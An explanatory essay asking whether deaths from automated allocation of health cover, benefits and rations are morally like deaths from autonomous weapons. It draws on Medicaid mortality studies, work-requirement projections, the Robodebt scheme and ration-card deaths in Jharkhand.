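# Deaths from Automated Allocation and Deaths from Targeting: Is There a Moral Difference?

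## What is being compared?

Hospitals, welfare agencies and insurers use software to help decide who gets scarce or conditional goods, such as a ventilator, a liver, a monthly payment or another week of nursing care. Some of these decisions foreseeably increase deaths. Armed forces have weapons that select and attack targets without a human choosing each one. Many scholars in ethics and law object to deaths from such weapons for reasons that have little to do with how many people die. It is an open question whether those reasons also apply to deaths from allocation.

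Two invented cases illustrate the question. In the insurance case, a health insurer uses a tool that predicts how long patients need rehabilitation after a hospital stay. The tool ends cover for 10,000 patients, and their risk of dying within a year rises from 10 per cent to 10.2 per cent. About 1,020 of them die within the year instead of about 1,000, and no one can identify the 20 additional deaths. An investigator with all 1,020 death certificates could say only that, on average, there is about a 2 per cent chance that the insurer's decision caused any given death, assuming that the decision saved nobody.

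In the weapon case, an armed force releases a weapon over an area. The weapon compares its sensor readings with a stored profile of an enemy fighter, selects 20 people who match, and kills them. Afterwards anyone can count the bodies and, with time, identify them.

The cases have equal death tolls by design, so any moral difference between them must come from something else. Real allocation decisions never come with such a clear death toll, and estimating one from hospital or welfare records is hard.

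### Allocation

An allocation system is software that scores or ranks potential recipients of a scarce or conditional good, or decides who receives it. Such goods include organs, benefits and insurance cover. An automated decision is one that software makes, or that a person makes by routinely following the software's output. The definition has to include that person because an insurer could otherwise avoid it by having a clerk approve whatever the software produces.

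A statistical death is one that a decision causes within a group, without anyone being able to say whose death it is. The 20 extra deaths in the insurance case are statistical. The term describes what people can know about these deaths, which are as real as any others.

Most of the examples come from four settings. In triage, a hospital with too few beds or ventilators scores patients by their chance of survival and treats those with better scores first. In benefits eligibility, an agency's software checks a claimant's records against the conditions for a payment or care service, then grants, reduces or stops it. In insurance authorisation, an insurer decides whether to pay for a treatment, or for more of it, sometimes using a prediction of how much a typical patient would need. Organ allocation ranks the people on a waiting list each time a donor organ becomes available. In triage and organ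 allocation, a ventilator or liver refused to one patient usually goes to another, whereas the money an insurer saves by refusing rehabilitation need not pay for anyone's treatment.

Little automated allocation requires artificial intelligence. Many systems use fixed rules, such as an income limit above which a payment stops, or ordinary regression, which fits weights to past cases. Since 2002 the United States has ranked most adults waiting for a liver by versions of the MELD score. The score began as a weighted sum of the logarithms of three blood-test results, which a nurse could work out on a pocket calculator. Statisticians had fitted the weights to the survival of earlier patients. The SOFA score, which several American states put into their COVID-19 triage plans, is even simpler. It adds up 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems.

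The moral question does not depend on the technique used to allocate care. If a patient dies because their rehabilitation cover ended, they have lost the same thing whether a neural network or a printed table set the end date, and in both cases the insurer let a general rule decide the case. The technique does matter for narrower questions, such as whether anyone could have predicted the output or can explain it afterwards.

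Autonomous weapons may use AI but need not, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). The paper counts landmines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons, because a mine applies force in response to what it senses and no human chooses the moment or the victim.

### Targeting

Targeting means selecting a person or object for attack, usually in several stages. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how planners following NATO doctrine start with a pool of candidate targets and apply one criterion after another until they have a shorter list that commanders approve for attack. An autonomous weapon takes over only some of the later steps. Its operators choose a category, such as enemy vehicles with certain features, and the weapon searches its area for members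 of that category by matching sensor data against a "target profile".

Allocation has a similar division of labour. Managers or officials write the criteria, and software identifies who meets them. In both cases, it is therefore imprecise to say that "the machine decides who dies", because people have made a large part of the decision before the machine starts work.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. According to Sari, the US Department of Defense and the ICRC both use similar wording. The June 2026 draft text from the United Nations talks on such weapons does too. It is still unclear exactly which weapons this definition covers. In *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz observed that if a homing munition counts as selecting its target, then autonomous weapons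 have existed since the Second World War. He left open whether it does.

The invented weapon case differs from how armed forces typically use these systems today. According to the ICRC, they generally use them against objects such as incoming missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians, and almost always with a human operator who can intervene. Mines are the exception, and their record is dreadful. The ICRC also sees the range of targets widening, and the moral objections apply most strongly to weapons that attack people, so this case is the right one for testing those objections.

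Armies use decision-support tools as well as autonomous weapons. These tools recommend targets to a human and apply no force themselves, and both Sari and the ICRC distinguish them from autonomous weapons. An insurer's tool used by a compliant clerk looks more like a decision-support tool used by a compliant officer than like a weapon that fires on its own. The comparison with autonomous weapons is fairest where an allocation system acts without human review, or where the review is a formality.

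### The objections to autonomous weapons

Four objections are central to the debate. The one lawyers and campaigners press hardest is that no one is responsible for what the weapon does. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that the weapon's opacity and unpredictability would make it hard to hold an operator or a developer to account. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, where someone ought to be answerable for a harm but no one fairly can be.

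According to the dignity objection, being killed by a machine wrongs the victim even when the attack is otherwise lawful, because a machine cannot recognise anyone as a person and so cannot respect the person it kills. *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) quotes Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who argued that the target of such a weapon has no chance of "appealing to the humanity of the enemy".

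Another objection is that autonomous weapons may kill people who are not liable to attack. A person is liable if, through their own conduct or role, they have lost the right not to be attacked. Human Rights Watch argues that machines cannot read the subtle clues that reveal what a human being intends. Horowitz gives the related example of a fighter who is putting down a weapon or seems about to surrender, whom a human soldier might spare. Unlike Heyns's objection, this one depends on how well the weapons perform. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and others expect machines to make fewer such errors than soldiers, who kill out of rage, revenge and exhaustion. If they are right, the objection is much weaker.

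Finally, autonomous weapons may make killing systematic and easy. Renic and Schwarz place them in a history of "cold" violence that includes the British campaign in the Second Boer War, when troops swept the country in organised drives and measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. They argue that fixed categories hide differences between individuals that might show an attack to be unjust, and that routine wears away the moral agency of the people who run the system. The worry about ease is separate and concerns the decision to use force in the first place. Horowitz reports a fear that leaders and soldiers will stop feeling responsible for force when they neither understand the machine's decisions nor answer for them. Artillery and manned aircraft once raised the same fear.

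### The claim of a single scale

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 civil society organisations that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, has made the most direct claim that allocation and targeting belong in the same category. Its short paper *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022), by Catherine Connolly, defines digital dehumanisation as reducing people to data and then using the data to make decisions, or take actions, that harm them. Connolly's examples range from exam grades set by an algorithm, through refused mortgages, wrongly denied welfare benefits and false accusations of fraud, to wrongful arrest after a facial recognition match. Connolly places autonomous weapons at "the severe end of the scale", and accepts that automated decisions about people are not always a problem but argues that they always carry a raised risk of becoming one.

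This scale ranks cases by the severity of the harm. Connolly puts weapons at the far end because the harm they threaten includes injury and death, while the harms that the paper lists for welfare systems stop short of that. But if ending a benefit or a course of treatment also kills people, it belongs at the severe end too, and the insurance case and the weapon case, with 20 dead in each, are equally severe. The campaign could accept that result, or it could say that severity covers more than the amount of harm. Stop Killer Robots' later briefing *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (2023) gives some support to the second reply, because it describes the targeting of people by these weapons as "violent" digital dehumanisation. The word "violent" suggests that violence matters in itself, and if it does, a single scale of harm doesn't capture everything that the campaign objects to.

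The campaign has since added a second idea. In Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*, its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, describes a "pipeline of harm" in which autonomous weapons are only the endpoint. The harm begins when someone collects personal data without informed consent, misuses it for control, and feeds it into algorithms that can eventually target individuals. Privacy International (2026) likewise places data-intensive technologies at the core of autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots also warns that technology often moves in the other direction, from the battlefield into policing and border control.

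The pipeline is a claim about causes, while the scale is a claim about moral likeness. An insurer's tool might wrong its patients in the way that a weapon wrongs its targets, even if it never passed data to any army. A harmless database could also end up guiding a weapon without anyone thinking that the database itself resembled a killing. Evidence for the pipeline would therefore give a reason to regulate data, but it would not show that deaths from allocation are open to the same objections as deaths from targeting. The campaign's remit reflects this difference, at least in part. When the campaign widened its work beyond autonomous weapons, it added decision-support systems and "the automation of harm by armed actors", which leaves out insurers and welfare agencies.

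One objection to the single scale is that a weapon of this kind is meant to kill and an allocation system is not. If everyone lives, the attack has failed, but the insurer still saves the cost of the rehabilitation, which is what it bought the tool to do. The contrast is starker in triage and organ allocation, where doctors usually adopt a score to save lives.

The reply is correct about the aim, but it settles the question only if the objections to autonomous weapons are fundamentally objections to aiming at death, and most of them do not appear to be. Soldiers with rifles also aim at death, and the critics object to something that autonomous weapons add or take away. Human Rights Watch's argument about accountability depends on the weapons being opaque and unpredictable, and a commercial prediction tool may be both. Heyns's argument depends on the victim having no human being to appeal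 to, and some people whose benefits are stopped by a computer may be in much the same position. The argument about liability looks different, because it seems to presuppose an attack, and it is far from clear that refusing to pay for someone's care is one.

The objections to autonomous weapons therefore have to be considered one at a time. For each objection, we can identify the feature of the weapons it depends on and ask whether allocation shares that feature. The answer may vary with the setting. Anyone can recompute a MELD score, for example, but most patients could not do the same with an insurer's proprietary model. If allocation lacks the feature, that is a real moral difference. If allocation has it, either the objection applies to allocation too or it was weaker against weapons than it seemed, since a principle that condemned every waiting list would be hard to believe. However,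 a shared feature need not matter equally in both cases. People might reasonably accept some opacity in a program that ranks patients but none in one that fires a weapon.

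## How can anyone tell that an allocation decision has cost lives?

The excess deaths from a decision are the deaths above the number there would have been had the decision been different. The arithmetic is short:

excess deaths = people affected × (risk of death with the decision − risk of death without it)

In the insurance case this comes to 10,000 × (0.102 − 0.100), or 20. An insurer's files usually show how many people lost cover, and death certificates show how many of them died. No record shows how many of them would have died if they had kept their cover. Anyone who claims that an allocation decision cost lives has to estimate that number, and most disputes about such claims are about the estimate.

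Simple comparisons of death rates are unreliable. Uninsured people die at higher rates than insured people, but they are also poorer, and some lost their insurance because they became too ill to work. Comparisons can also understate the harm. If an insurer tends to end rehabilitation cover for patients who are recovering well, those patients may outlive the ones who kept it, making the decision look harmless or even beneficial. The cleanest solution is a lottery, because chance alone decides who gets cover. Where there has been no lottery, economists look for something close to one, such as a law that took effect in some states but not others.

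A fair comparison also requires many patients. If 10,000 patients each have a 10 per cent risk of dying in a year, chance typically moves the number of deaths about 30 either way, so the insurer in the invented case would not notice 20 extra deaths. To reliably detect a rise from 10 to 10.2 per cent, researchers would need two randomly chosen groups of roughly 360,000 patients each.

### Evidence from health insurance

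Much of the best evidence concerns Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. Oregon held a lottery for Medicaid places in 2008, which was an ideal design but too small. The economists Angela Wyse and Bruce Meyer, in a letter that appears in The Bulwark's *One Big Deadly Bill*, point out that only about 70 deaths occurred among 9,000 new enrollees. Two groups expected to have 70 deaths each can differ by 20 through chance, and an effect large enough to matter might be no bigger than that. Oregon's result is therefore compatible with both no effect and a substantial one, although some opponents of Medicaid expansion have cited it as proof that cover saves no lives.

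*Health Insurance and Mortality* (Goldin, Lurie and McCubbin, 2021) reports a much larger experiment, run by the US tax authority, the IRS, among households that had paid a tax penalty for going without health insurance. The IRS sent letters to 3.9 million of these households, chosen at random, and none to the rest. The letters explained the penalty and how to get coverage but offered no money or treatment. Over the next two years, more of the recipients had insurance, and among previously uninsured people aged 45 to 64, there was one fewer death for about every 1,650 who got a letter.

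The IRS chose the recipients at random, so this is strong evidence that cover saves some lives, but the number saved is very uncertain. The letters raised insurance enrolment by only 1.2 percentage points, so the whole fall in deaths has to come from a very small share of the recipients. Wyse and Meyer (2023), in *Saved by Medicaid*, converted the result into a percentage fall in the risk of death for people who gained cover. Their central estimate was 122 per cent, which is impossible, and the confidence interval extended down to 28 per cent.

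Wyse and Meyer's own study is far more precise. They linked the 2010 census to tax, Medicaid and death records for 37.5 million low-income adults aged 19 to 59 with no qualifying disability. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 let states open Medicaid to such adults, which some states did at different dates and others never did. Wyse and Meyer compared the change in death rates in states that expanded Medicaid with the change over the same years in states that had not.

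The method assumes that death rates in the two sets of states would have moved in parallel if none had expanded Medicaid. Wyse and Meyer found that the rates did move in parallel before the expansion. They also looked at better-off people in the same states, few of whom gained Medicaid, and found no significant change in their death rate. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which limited their freedom to pick a striking result.

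Expansion raised the share of the group on Medicaid by about 11.7 percentage points and lowered the group's death rate by 2.5 per cent. Most people in the group had no change in insurance, so if the entire fall in deaths was among those who newly enrolled, their risk of death fell by about 21 per cent (2.5 divided by 0.117). NBER's *Medicaid’s Lifesaving Effects on Low-Income Adults* (2025), a summary of the later version of the study, gives the same figures and an estimate of about 27,400 lives saved.

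The size of the effect is still very uncertain. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, stressed in an attack on claims of much higher death tolls that the 2.5 per cent could be as low as 0.4 or as high as 4.5. For new enrollees, the interval runs from 3.7 to 38 per cent. When Wyse and Meyer added disabled people to the sample, the effect on the whole group shrank to 1.3 per cent and was no longer statistically significant at the usual level. Still, the tax letters and the expansion study together make it hard to conclude that cover makes no difference to deaths among poor adults.

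These studies also measure the effect of gaining cover, whereas people cut off by an allocation system lose it. Most projections assume that the harm from losing cover equals the benefit from gaining it. That may be too pessimistic, because someone who has already had an operation keeps its benefit, or too optimistic, because someone who depends on a daily medicine can get worse quickly.

Direct evidence about losing coverage is thinner and mixed. In a letter to two senators, Werner, Coe and Roberts (2025) and researchers at Yale drew on a study of older and disabled people who lost a drug subsidy along with Medicaid. Their figures imply about 13 extra deaths a year for every 1,000 such people, a rate that should not be applied to healthy 30-year-olds. The Paragon Health Institute, a conservative think tank, compared Arkansas adults who faced a Medicaid work requirement in 2018 with adults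 whose age exempted them, and found no detectable effect on preventable hospital visits. However, the Arkansas rule lasted less than a year, and hospital visits are only a rough guide to deaths.

### Projected deaths from Medicaid work requirements

A 2025 US law will soon apply a rule of this kind to nearly 20 million people. According to the law firm Manatt's *CMS’ Medicaid Work Requirements Rule*, adults who have Medicaid through the expansion must show 80 hours a month of work, study or volunteering. Exemptions cover pregnancy, medical frailty and some other circumstances. The requirement starts on 1 January 2027, but the Trump administration has let states wait until 1 July before they remove anyone, as ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026) explains. *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months* (Landi,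 2026) describes the delay as a chance for states to test and improve their eligibility systems. Iowa, which was due to begin on 1 December 2026, declined the delay.

Since the deaths have not happened yet, researchers can only estimate them by multiplying the number of people expected to lose cover by the added risk of death. Pandey, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Work Requirements and Health*, began with 36.2 million people at risk under early proposals and assumed that 22.3 per cent of them, or 8.1 million, would lose cover, as in Arkansas. They then applied the higher risk of death that an observational study from 2009 had found among the uninsured. This gave 11,825 extra deaths a year, or about 146 for every 100,000 people losing cover, with an uncertainty interval of 2,421 to 24,367 deaths. The law that passed is narrower than those proposals and applies the requirements only to the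 expansion group. A revision of *Work Requirements and Health* models a wider set of scenarios, including one with that limit, for which it projects 10,851 deaths a year among people aged 19 to 64.

Basu and colleagues modelled all of the bill's Medicaid changes in *JAMA Health Forum* and reached a much lower figure. They used a microsimulation, which applies a policy to a large set of simulated people. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Proposed Medicaid Changes Could Lead to Thousands of Preventable Deaths* (2025) gives their result as nearly 1,500 deaths a year if 10.3 million people leave Medicaid. That is about 15 deaths per 100,000 people leaving, a tenth of Pandey and colleagues' rate.

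Most other projections fall towards the upper end. Lutton's *Medicaid Cuts Could Lead to More Than 16,500 Medically Preventable Deaths* describes one by Gaffney and colleagues in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Medical Economics describes another, from *The Lancet*, of what would happen if the expansion ended altogether.

| Projection | People losing cover | Extra deaths a year | Deaths per 100,000 losing cover |
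|---|---|---|---|
| Gaffney and colleagues, in Lutton | 7.6 million | 16,642 | 219 |
| Werner and colleagues | 7.7 million | 11,300 | 147 |
| Pandey and colleagues | 8.1 million | 11,825 | 146 |
| *The Lancet*, in Medical Economics | 15.5 million | 14,660 | 95 |
| Basu and colleagues, in Managed Healthcare Executive | 10.3 million | about 1,500 | 15 |

Each rate in the last column is the ratio of the figures in the two columns before it. The rates for Werner and Pandey are nearly identical, but they don't independently confirm each other because the two teams share members and used the same method.

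A small part of the tenfold gap comes from who is counted as losing cover, because some of the 10.3 million people leaving Medicaid would find other insurance. If only the 7.6 million whom Gaffney and colleagues expected to become uninsured are at risk, Basu and colleagues' rate rises to about 20, still far below 146.

Different denominators probably explain most of the rest. *Medicaid expansion and variability in mortality in the USA* (Lee, Dodge and Terrault, 2021) linked expansion to 11.8 fewer deaths a year per 100,000 adults, counting all adults aged 25 to 64. Most of those adults had insurance through an employer and gained nothing from Medicaid. The expansion states have about 192 million adults, of whom about 15 million, or one in 13, have expansion cover. If all the benefit went to that one in 13, then 11.8 deaths per 100,000 adults equals 151 per 100,000 people with the cover. A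 modeller who multiplies the number of people losing cover by 11.8 per 100,000 will get a total about 13 times too small. Basu and colleagues' rate is close to the population-wide one, which suggests that they did something like this.

Impact Counter's *Medicaid Impact Methodology* (2025), by a group of public health researchers, shows how much depends on such choices. The group assumed that 6.9 million expansion adults would lose coverage, and projected either 1,481 or 10,428 deaths a year. The higher figure uses Lee and colleagues' rate, scaled up as above. The lower one uses Wyse and Meyer's estimate that expansion saves roughly 3,220 lives a year, spread over all 15 million current enrollees. This makes it too low, because Wyse and Meyer counted only people who were already adults on low incomes around 2010, and many current enrollees were not.

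Wyse and Meyer's data allow a rough check. About 5 per cent of their sample died over 12 years, or some 420 per 100,000 a year. If people who lose cover have that average risk and lose the whole 21 per cent benefit, there are about 90 extra deaths per 100,000 a year. The confidence interval gives a range of roughly 15 to 160. Pandey and colleagues' estimate is on the high side, and Basu and colleagues' is at the bottom. Pandey and colleagues' may be high because uninsured people differ from insured people in ways that the 2009 study could not fully adjust for. Some advocates use higher figures than either. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, assumed one death for every 316 people losing cover, twice the top of that range.

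### Deaths from the rule and deaths from the software

The number of deaths attributed to a decision depends on what the decision is compared with. Senator Bernie Sanders said that the 2025 law would kill 51,000 people a year, citing Werner and colleagues. FactCheck.org objected in *Big Beautiful Bill Projected to Lead to Preventable Deaths* (2025) that 8,811 of those deaths would come from the expiry of some insurance subsidies, which was not part of the law. Only 11,300 would come from the loss of cover under the law itself, and most of the others from lost drug subsidies and weaker staffing rules in nursing homes.

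We find the deaths due to a rule by comparing what happens under the rule with what would happen without it. We find the deaths due to automating the rule by comparing what happens under the automated rule with what would happen if clerks applied the same rule on paper. Suppose that in the insurance case, the insurer's nurses would have followed a printed guideline and ended cover for the same patients on the same days. Then the software caused none of the 20 deaths that resulted from the decision to end cover.

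Automation may well save lives under Medicaid work requirements. The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, modelled enrolment in the Medicaid expansion in 2028. Healthcare Dive reports that it projected 18.4 million enrollees without the new rules and 13.5, 10.5 or 8.3 million with them, depending on how hard states try to protect eligible people. That is a loss of 4.9 to 10.1 million, including people who drop out because the law also doubles eligibility checks to two a year. In the scenario with the smallest losses, states use automatic data-matching, in which computers check existing records to see whether someone meets the requirement, as Michigan Public (2026) explains. In the scenario with the largest losses, far more people have to prove it themselves.

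At 90 deaths per 100,000, the smallest coverage losses would mean about 4,400 extra deaths a year and the largest about 9,100. The rule causes deaths in both scenarios, but about 4,700 fewer in the one with better protection. Not all of that difference is due to software. AJMC's *5 Groups at Highest Risk of Losing Medicaid Coverage Under OBBBA* (2026) notes that the scenarios also differ in how broadly states define exemptions. The people data-matching protects are also mostly employed and probably healthier than average, so fewer of them would have died.

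The software's purpose matters because software can add to the burden of proving eligibility or reduce it. In Arkansas, enrollees had to report their hours, and Pandey and colleagues note that many who lost cover blamed confusing rules and trouble with the online portal, which added to the burden. Data-matching removes some of it, but even good matching will miss people such as the self-employed, whose hours may not appear in any payroll database. *Medicaid work requirements could shrink enrollment by up to 10 million people* (Becker's) reports that between 19 and 37 per cent of working people could lose cover despite meeting the requirement. Some states will also run the checks on computer systems that are decades old. A person who dies after a failed match may have died because of a software fault, even if paper forms would have cut off more people overall.

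### Why the numbers do not identify the victims

Better data would narrow all these estimates, but even a perfect estimate would not tell anyone which deaths the decision caused. The chance of about 2 per cent that the insurer's decision caused any given death in the insurance case is the added risk as a share of the total risk:

(risk with the decision − risk without it) ÷ risk with the decision = 0.002 ÷ 0.102

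This calculation needs several assumptions beyond a correct baseline of 1,000 deaths.

This estimate assumes that the decision saved nobody. If ending cover killed 50 patients and saved 30, perhaps by keeping them away from infections in a nursing home, the net toll would still be 20, but the chance that the decision caused any given death would be about 5 per cent. The estimate also counts a death as caused only if the patient would otherwise have survived the year. A patient who died in March but would otherwise have died in October lost seven months and is not among the 20. Counting such deaths would make the figure higher, possibly much higher.

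Finally, the calculation treats the 1,020 patients as indistinguishable, but an investigator would learn details that distinguish them. One may have died in a car crash that had nothing to do with rehabilitation, and another in a fall at home the day after physiotherapy stopped. The chance would be close to zero for the first and well above 2 per cent for the second.

Civil courts in the United States and England generally ask whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm, which means a chance above 50 per cent. Statistics alone can meet that standard only if the decision more than doubled the risk. In the insurance case, the risk would have had to exceed 20 per cent, but it rose only to 10.2 per cent. Losing Medicaid would not meet the standard either. If losing cover reverses the 21 per cent reduction in mortality that Wyse and Meyer found, about 21 per cent of deaths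 among people who lost it are excess. Even the top of their interval gives only 38 per cent.

The more-likely-than-not standard works badly for harms of this kind, whether it leads to a win for the insurer or for the families. If all 1,020 families sued with only the statistics as evidence, all of them would lose, even if everyone in court agreed that the insurer had caused 20 of the deaths. If the risk had instead risen from 10 to 21 per cent, 2,100 patients would have died, and the chance that the insurer had caused any given death would be 52 per cent. Every family could then win, including the 1,000 whose relatives would have died anyway. To show a higher probability than the group average, a family needs evidence about its own relative, such as a record of the treatment that stopped and a doctor's explanation of why stopping it was fatal.

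## Which benefits and insurance systems have been tied to deaths?

Population studies can show that losing health cover raises the number of deaths, but they do not link any one death to a particular system. Evidence about particular systems usually comes from individual cases, in which someone died shortly after a letter or refusal and their family is trying to show that the two are connected. Such disputes have arisen over a debt-recovery scheme in Australia, food rations in the Indian state of Jharkhand, and a tool that predicts nursing-home stays in the United States. A fourth system, a trial of automated approvals in American Medicare, has so far led to complaints about delay.

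### Robodebt

Under a scheme popularly known as Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services tried between 2015 and 2019 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. It reassessed whether people had been entitled to money they had already spent. Recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight, and the more they earned, the less they were paid for that fortnight. The department suspected that many people reported too little. It checked their reports against tax records but used only the yearly total.

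The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method, known as income averaging. The software divided a person's earnings for the tax year evenly across its 26 fortnights and compared this average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to show that they had reported correctly, and demanded repayment if they did not.

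Suppose that a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, loses her job, and lives on benefits from January to June. The benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above $100. (The real rules were more complicated.) She truthfully reports no earnings for 13 fortnights and receives $6,500. Her earnings for the year come to 13 × $2,000, or $26,000, which the software treats as $1,000 in every fortnight. At that level of earnings, her benefit would have been only:

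$500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50

The software therefore finds an overpayment of $450 in each of the 13 fortnights. The department asks for $5,850 from someone who owes nothing.

Deanna Amato, whose court case led the government to concede in 2019 that the scheme was unlawful, had a similar working year. She worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student payment. Such years were common, according to an Austaxpolicy article by a researcher who analysed departmental data for the public inquiry into the scheme. Among people on benefits who had earnings, fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments had a stable income across the year, compared with about 5 per cent of unemployed people and older students, and between 5 and 10 per cent of parents. For nearly everyone else, averaging would give the wrong income for at least some fortnights.

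The department had good reason to know this. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) mentions an internal analysis from 2014, in which just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amount staff worked out by hand. Some people did owe money, but the department could not determine how much using a method with that record.

Before the software existed, staff occasionally averaged a recipient's income, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was regular. From July 2015 they used averaging far more often in a manual programme, and the online system started a year later. Much of the harm therefore came from the averaging rule, and clerks applying it by hand could have produced the same false debts. Automation let the department issue these debts in huge numbers and removed the employees who might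 have noticed, for example, that someone had started a course in January.

It also left recipients to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. In the 2015 pilot, about 60 per cent of people never replied to the department. In 2017 the department restored a manual step before staff could raise an averaged debt, yet averaging was still used in between 52 and 66 per cent of debts over the next three financial years. The manual step did not make the process much safer because staff applied the same formula.

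Estimates of how many people the scheme affected vary because they count different things. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* gives more than 440,000 people, and the BBC's *Robodebt* gives more than half a million. The department sent more letters than either figure because many letters led to no debt.

#### The deaths

Under Robodebt, the department sent 925,000 letters between July 2016 and October 2018 asking people to explain a mismatch in their income, and 2,030 recipients died at some point after getting one. Posts on social media often claim that Robodebt killed all 2,030, but the figure counts deaths from any cause, as McCutchan explains in *No evidence to show Robodebt caused more than 2,000 deaths*. The department did not record why these people died. It had classed 663 of them as vulnerable, for reasons such as homelessness,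 domestic violence or mental illness.

Some people in any group that large would die over two years, and no one appears to have compared the recipients with similar people who got no letter. Jane Pirkis, who directs the Centre for Mental Health at the University of Melbourne, estimated that about 6,500 people died by suicide in Australia over the same period. She thought it unlikely that Robodebt had caused almost a third of those deaths, though she did not doubt that it had led to some.

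The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide, Rhys Cauzzo, aged 28, and Jarrad Madgwick, aged 22. It also described another death that appeared to have resulted from a letter sent in 2017. The Commission was confident that there had been other deaths, and found that the scheme had caused the despair in which people took their own lives. It gave no total. Services Australia, as the department is now called, had no figures, and the Commission accepted that it was hard to see how anyone could collect them reliably.

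Madgwick's mother told SBS News, in *Anti-Corruption Commission says two people involved in Robodebt engaged in corrupt conduct*, that her son died within hours of learning of a $2,000 debt. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and a debt notice may be the last of several troubles. Still, her account is individual evidence, which the 2,030 figure lacks. Evidence of this kind is why an inquiry could connect a few deaths to the scheme even though nobody could say how many there were in total.

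#### What officials knew

Officials were warned early that the method was probably unlawful. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which oversaw benefits policy, advised that debts based on averaged income might not be consistent with legislation that based entitlement on fortnightly income. Human Services responded by removing words such as "averaging" and "smoothing" from its minister's brief. In March 2015 Cabinet received a proposal stating that the way income was assessed would not change.

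In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, looked into the scheme. The Royal Commission found that Social Services first withheld the 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman and then handed it over with a false explanation. The Ombudsman accepted the department's assurance that the scheme was lawful, and debts based on averaging continued until November 2019.

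Some senior people also knew about deaths. The department had learned in September 2015 that Cauzzo had anxiety and depression and had thought about suicide, which should have led staff to mark his file as vulnerable. When the press reported his death in January 2017, two of the department's most senior officials were, in the Commission's judgment, concerned above all with distancing the death from the scheme. By July 2017 the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families believed the scheme had contributed, but he did not order a comprehensive review.

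Tudge denies that he was indifferent. According to Osborne, in *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm*, he replied that officials routinely investigated every suicide linked to the benefits agency. That may be so, but officials were checking whether staff had handled a particular case correctly, which could not reveal that the procedure itself was dangerous. From mid-2017 at least, it is hard to describe further deaths as unforeseeable.

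#### Who was held to account

In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million, which The Independent describes as part of the largest compensation package in the country's history. Together with A$1.76 billion in cancelled and refunded debts and A$112 million in earlier damages, the total is about A$2.4 billion, more than the A$1.7 billion the scheme was supposed to save.

Individuals have faced fewer consequences. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officers during preparation of the 2015 Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It referred neither to prosecutors,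 because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who was minister for social services when Cabinet approved the scheme and later became prime minister. The Royal Commission had found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) presents the new report as clearing him of that charge too. Both adverse findings concern deceiving other officials, and neither holds anyone responsible for a death.

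The Royal Commission had kept one chapter of its report sealed to avoid prejudicing possible trials. The government released the chapter in the same week as the corruption findings. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the chapter recommended investigations by the federal police, the anti-corruption body and several others, and that all of those investigations had finished by then. Madgwick's mother complained to SBS News that "nothing's been public". The anti-corruption body had held all 35 days of its hearings in private.

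### Ration cards in Jharkhand

The disputed deaths in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, involve people who did not receive subsidized food. India's Public Distribution System sells grain at a nominal price to households with a ration card. In the 2010s, the authorities linked these cards to Aadhaar, a national identity number tied to a person's fingerprints and iris scans.

The link made two automated checks possible. Officials checked which ration cards had no Aadhaar number attached and cancelled many of them. At the ration shop, a machine compared the customer's fingerprint with the Aadhaar record over the internet, and the dealer would normally refuse to hand over the grain if they didn't match. Neither check measured how badly a household needed food. A match could fail because somebody was cheating, but also because of worn fingertips, a weak phone signal or a clerk's typing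 error.

The best-known case is Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl from Simdega district in Jharkhand who died in September 2017. Her mother, Koili Devi, said that her daughter died asking for rice, and that the family had received no rations for months because officials had cancelled its ration card, which was not linked to Aadhaar. State officials said that the girl died of malaria. The Right to Food Campaign, a network of Indian activists, listed around 20 hunger deaths in the state over the next two years or so, and traced several of them to cancelled cards or failed fingerprint checks. The state government generally blamed illness and denied that these people had starved.

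The two explanations are more compatible than either side tended to admit. Hunger weakens the body's defences, so malaria can kill a malnourished child who would have survived it with enough to eat. A correct diagnosis of malaria therefore doesn't show whether the rations would have saved her. To find out, investigators would need a medical examination soon after the death and a reliable account of what the household had been eating. They seldom have either in poor villages.

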